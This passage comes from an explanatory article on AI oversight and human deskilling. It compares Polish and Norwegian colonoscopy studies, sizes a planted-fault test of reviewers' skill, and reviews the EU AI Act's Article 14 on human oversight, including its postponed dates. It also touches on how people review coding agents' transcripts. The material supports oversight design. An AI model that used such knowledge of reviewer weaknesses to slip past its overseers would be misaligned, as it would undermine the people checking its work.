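Even if AI did cause it, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They had an average of nearly 28 years' experience, and three months is a short time to lose the ability to recognise adenomas. They may just have paid less attention on days when the software was off. The difference matters to an overseer because inattentive reviewers may only need a reminder that nobody else is checking, while reviewers who have lost skill need retraining. The doctors also found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, at almost exactly the same rate as before, although there were too few of these to rule out a change.

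A newer study found no loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. They measured how often the doctors found a growth at least 5 mm across:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
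|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors did better with AI. They seemed to keep some of the gain afterwards, but this lasting gain disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between the doctors. The three doctors with the lowest initial detection rates did few of the examinations in the last period, which raised the group's overall rate. The experienced doctors showed no reliable change at any point.

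Pedersen and colleagues planned their study in advance and followed the doctors for longer, which makes it the better test. But it included only six experienced doctors, and its margin of error runs from about 23% to about 31%, so it can't rule out a rise, or a fall nearly as large as the one in Poland. It also didn't count growths smaller than 5 mm, which the Polish study counted if they were adenomas. Both results could be right if doctors who are used to AI mainly overlook small growths.

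Together, the two studies are weak evidence that experienced people lose skill within months of starting to use AI. They provide little evidence about what happens over several years, or to people who have never learned to do the work without AI. An overseer could use planted faults to track its own reviewers' skill, but it would need about 290 faults before a decline and another 290 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting that unassisted reviewers now catch 70% of faults instead of 80%.

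### What European law asks

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The article doesn't forbid the people overseeing a system from using AI to help them.

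Awareness of over-reliance may not achieve much by itself, since an on-screen warning did not prevent it among Jain and colleagues' raters. The World Economic Forum article argues that the law should require overseers to show that they can override a system. It also asks whether they could still do the job without AI, which Article 14 doesn't require anyone to test.

It also doesn't apply yet. According to National Law Review, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products such as medical devices, the law firm VdA gives the new date as 2 August 2028. Even then, the article will cover only high-risk systems, which would not normally include a company's own coding agents. The company will still largely decide whether the people who read those agents' transcripts may use AI.
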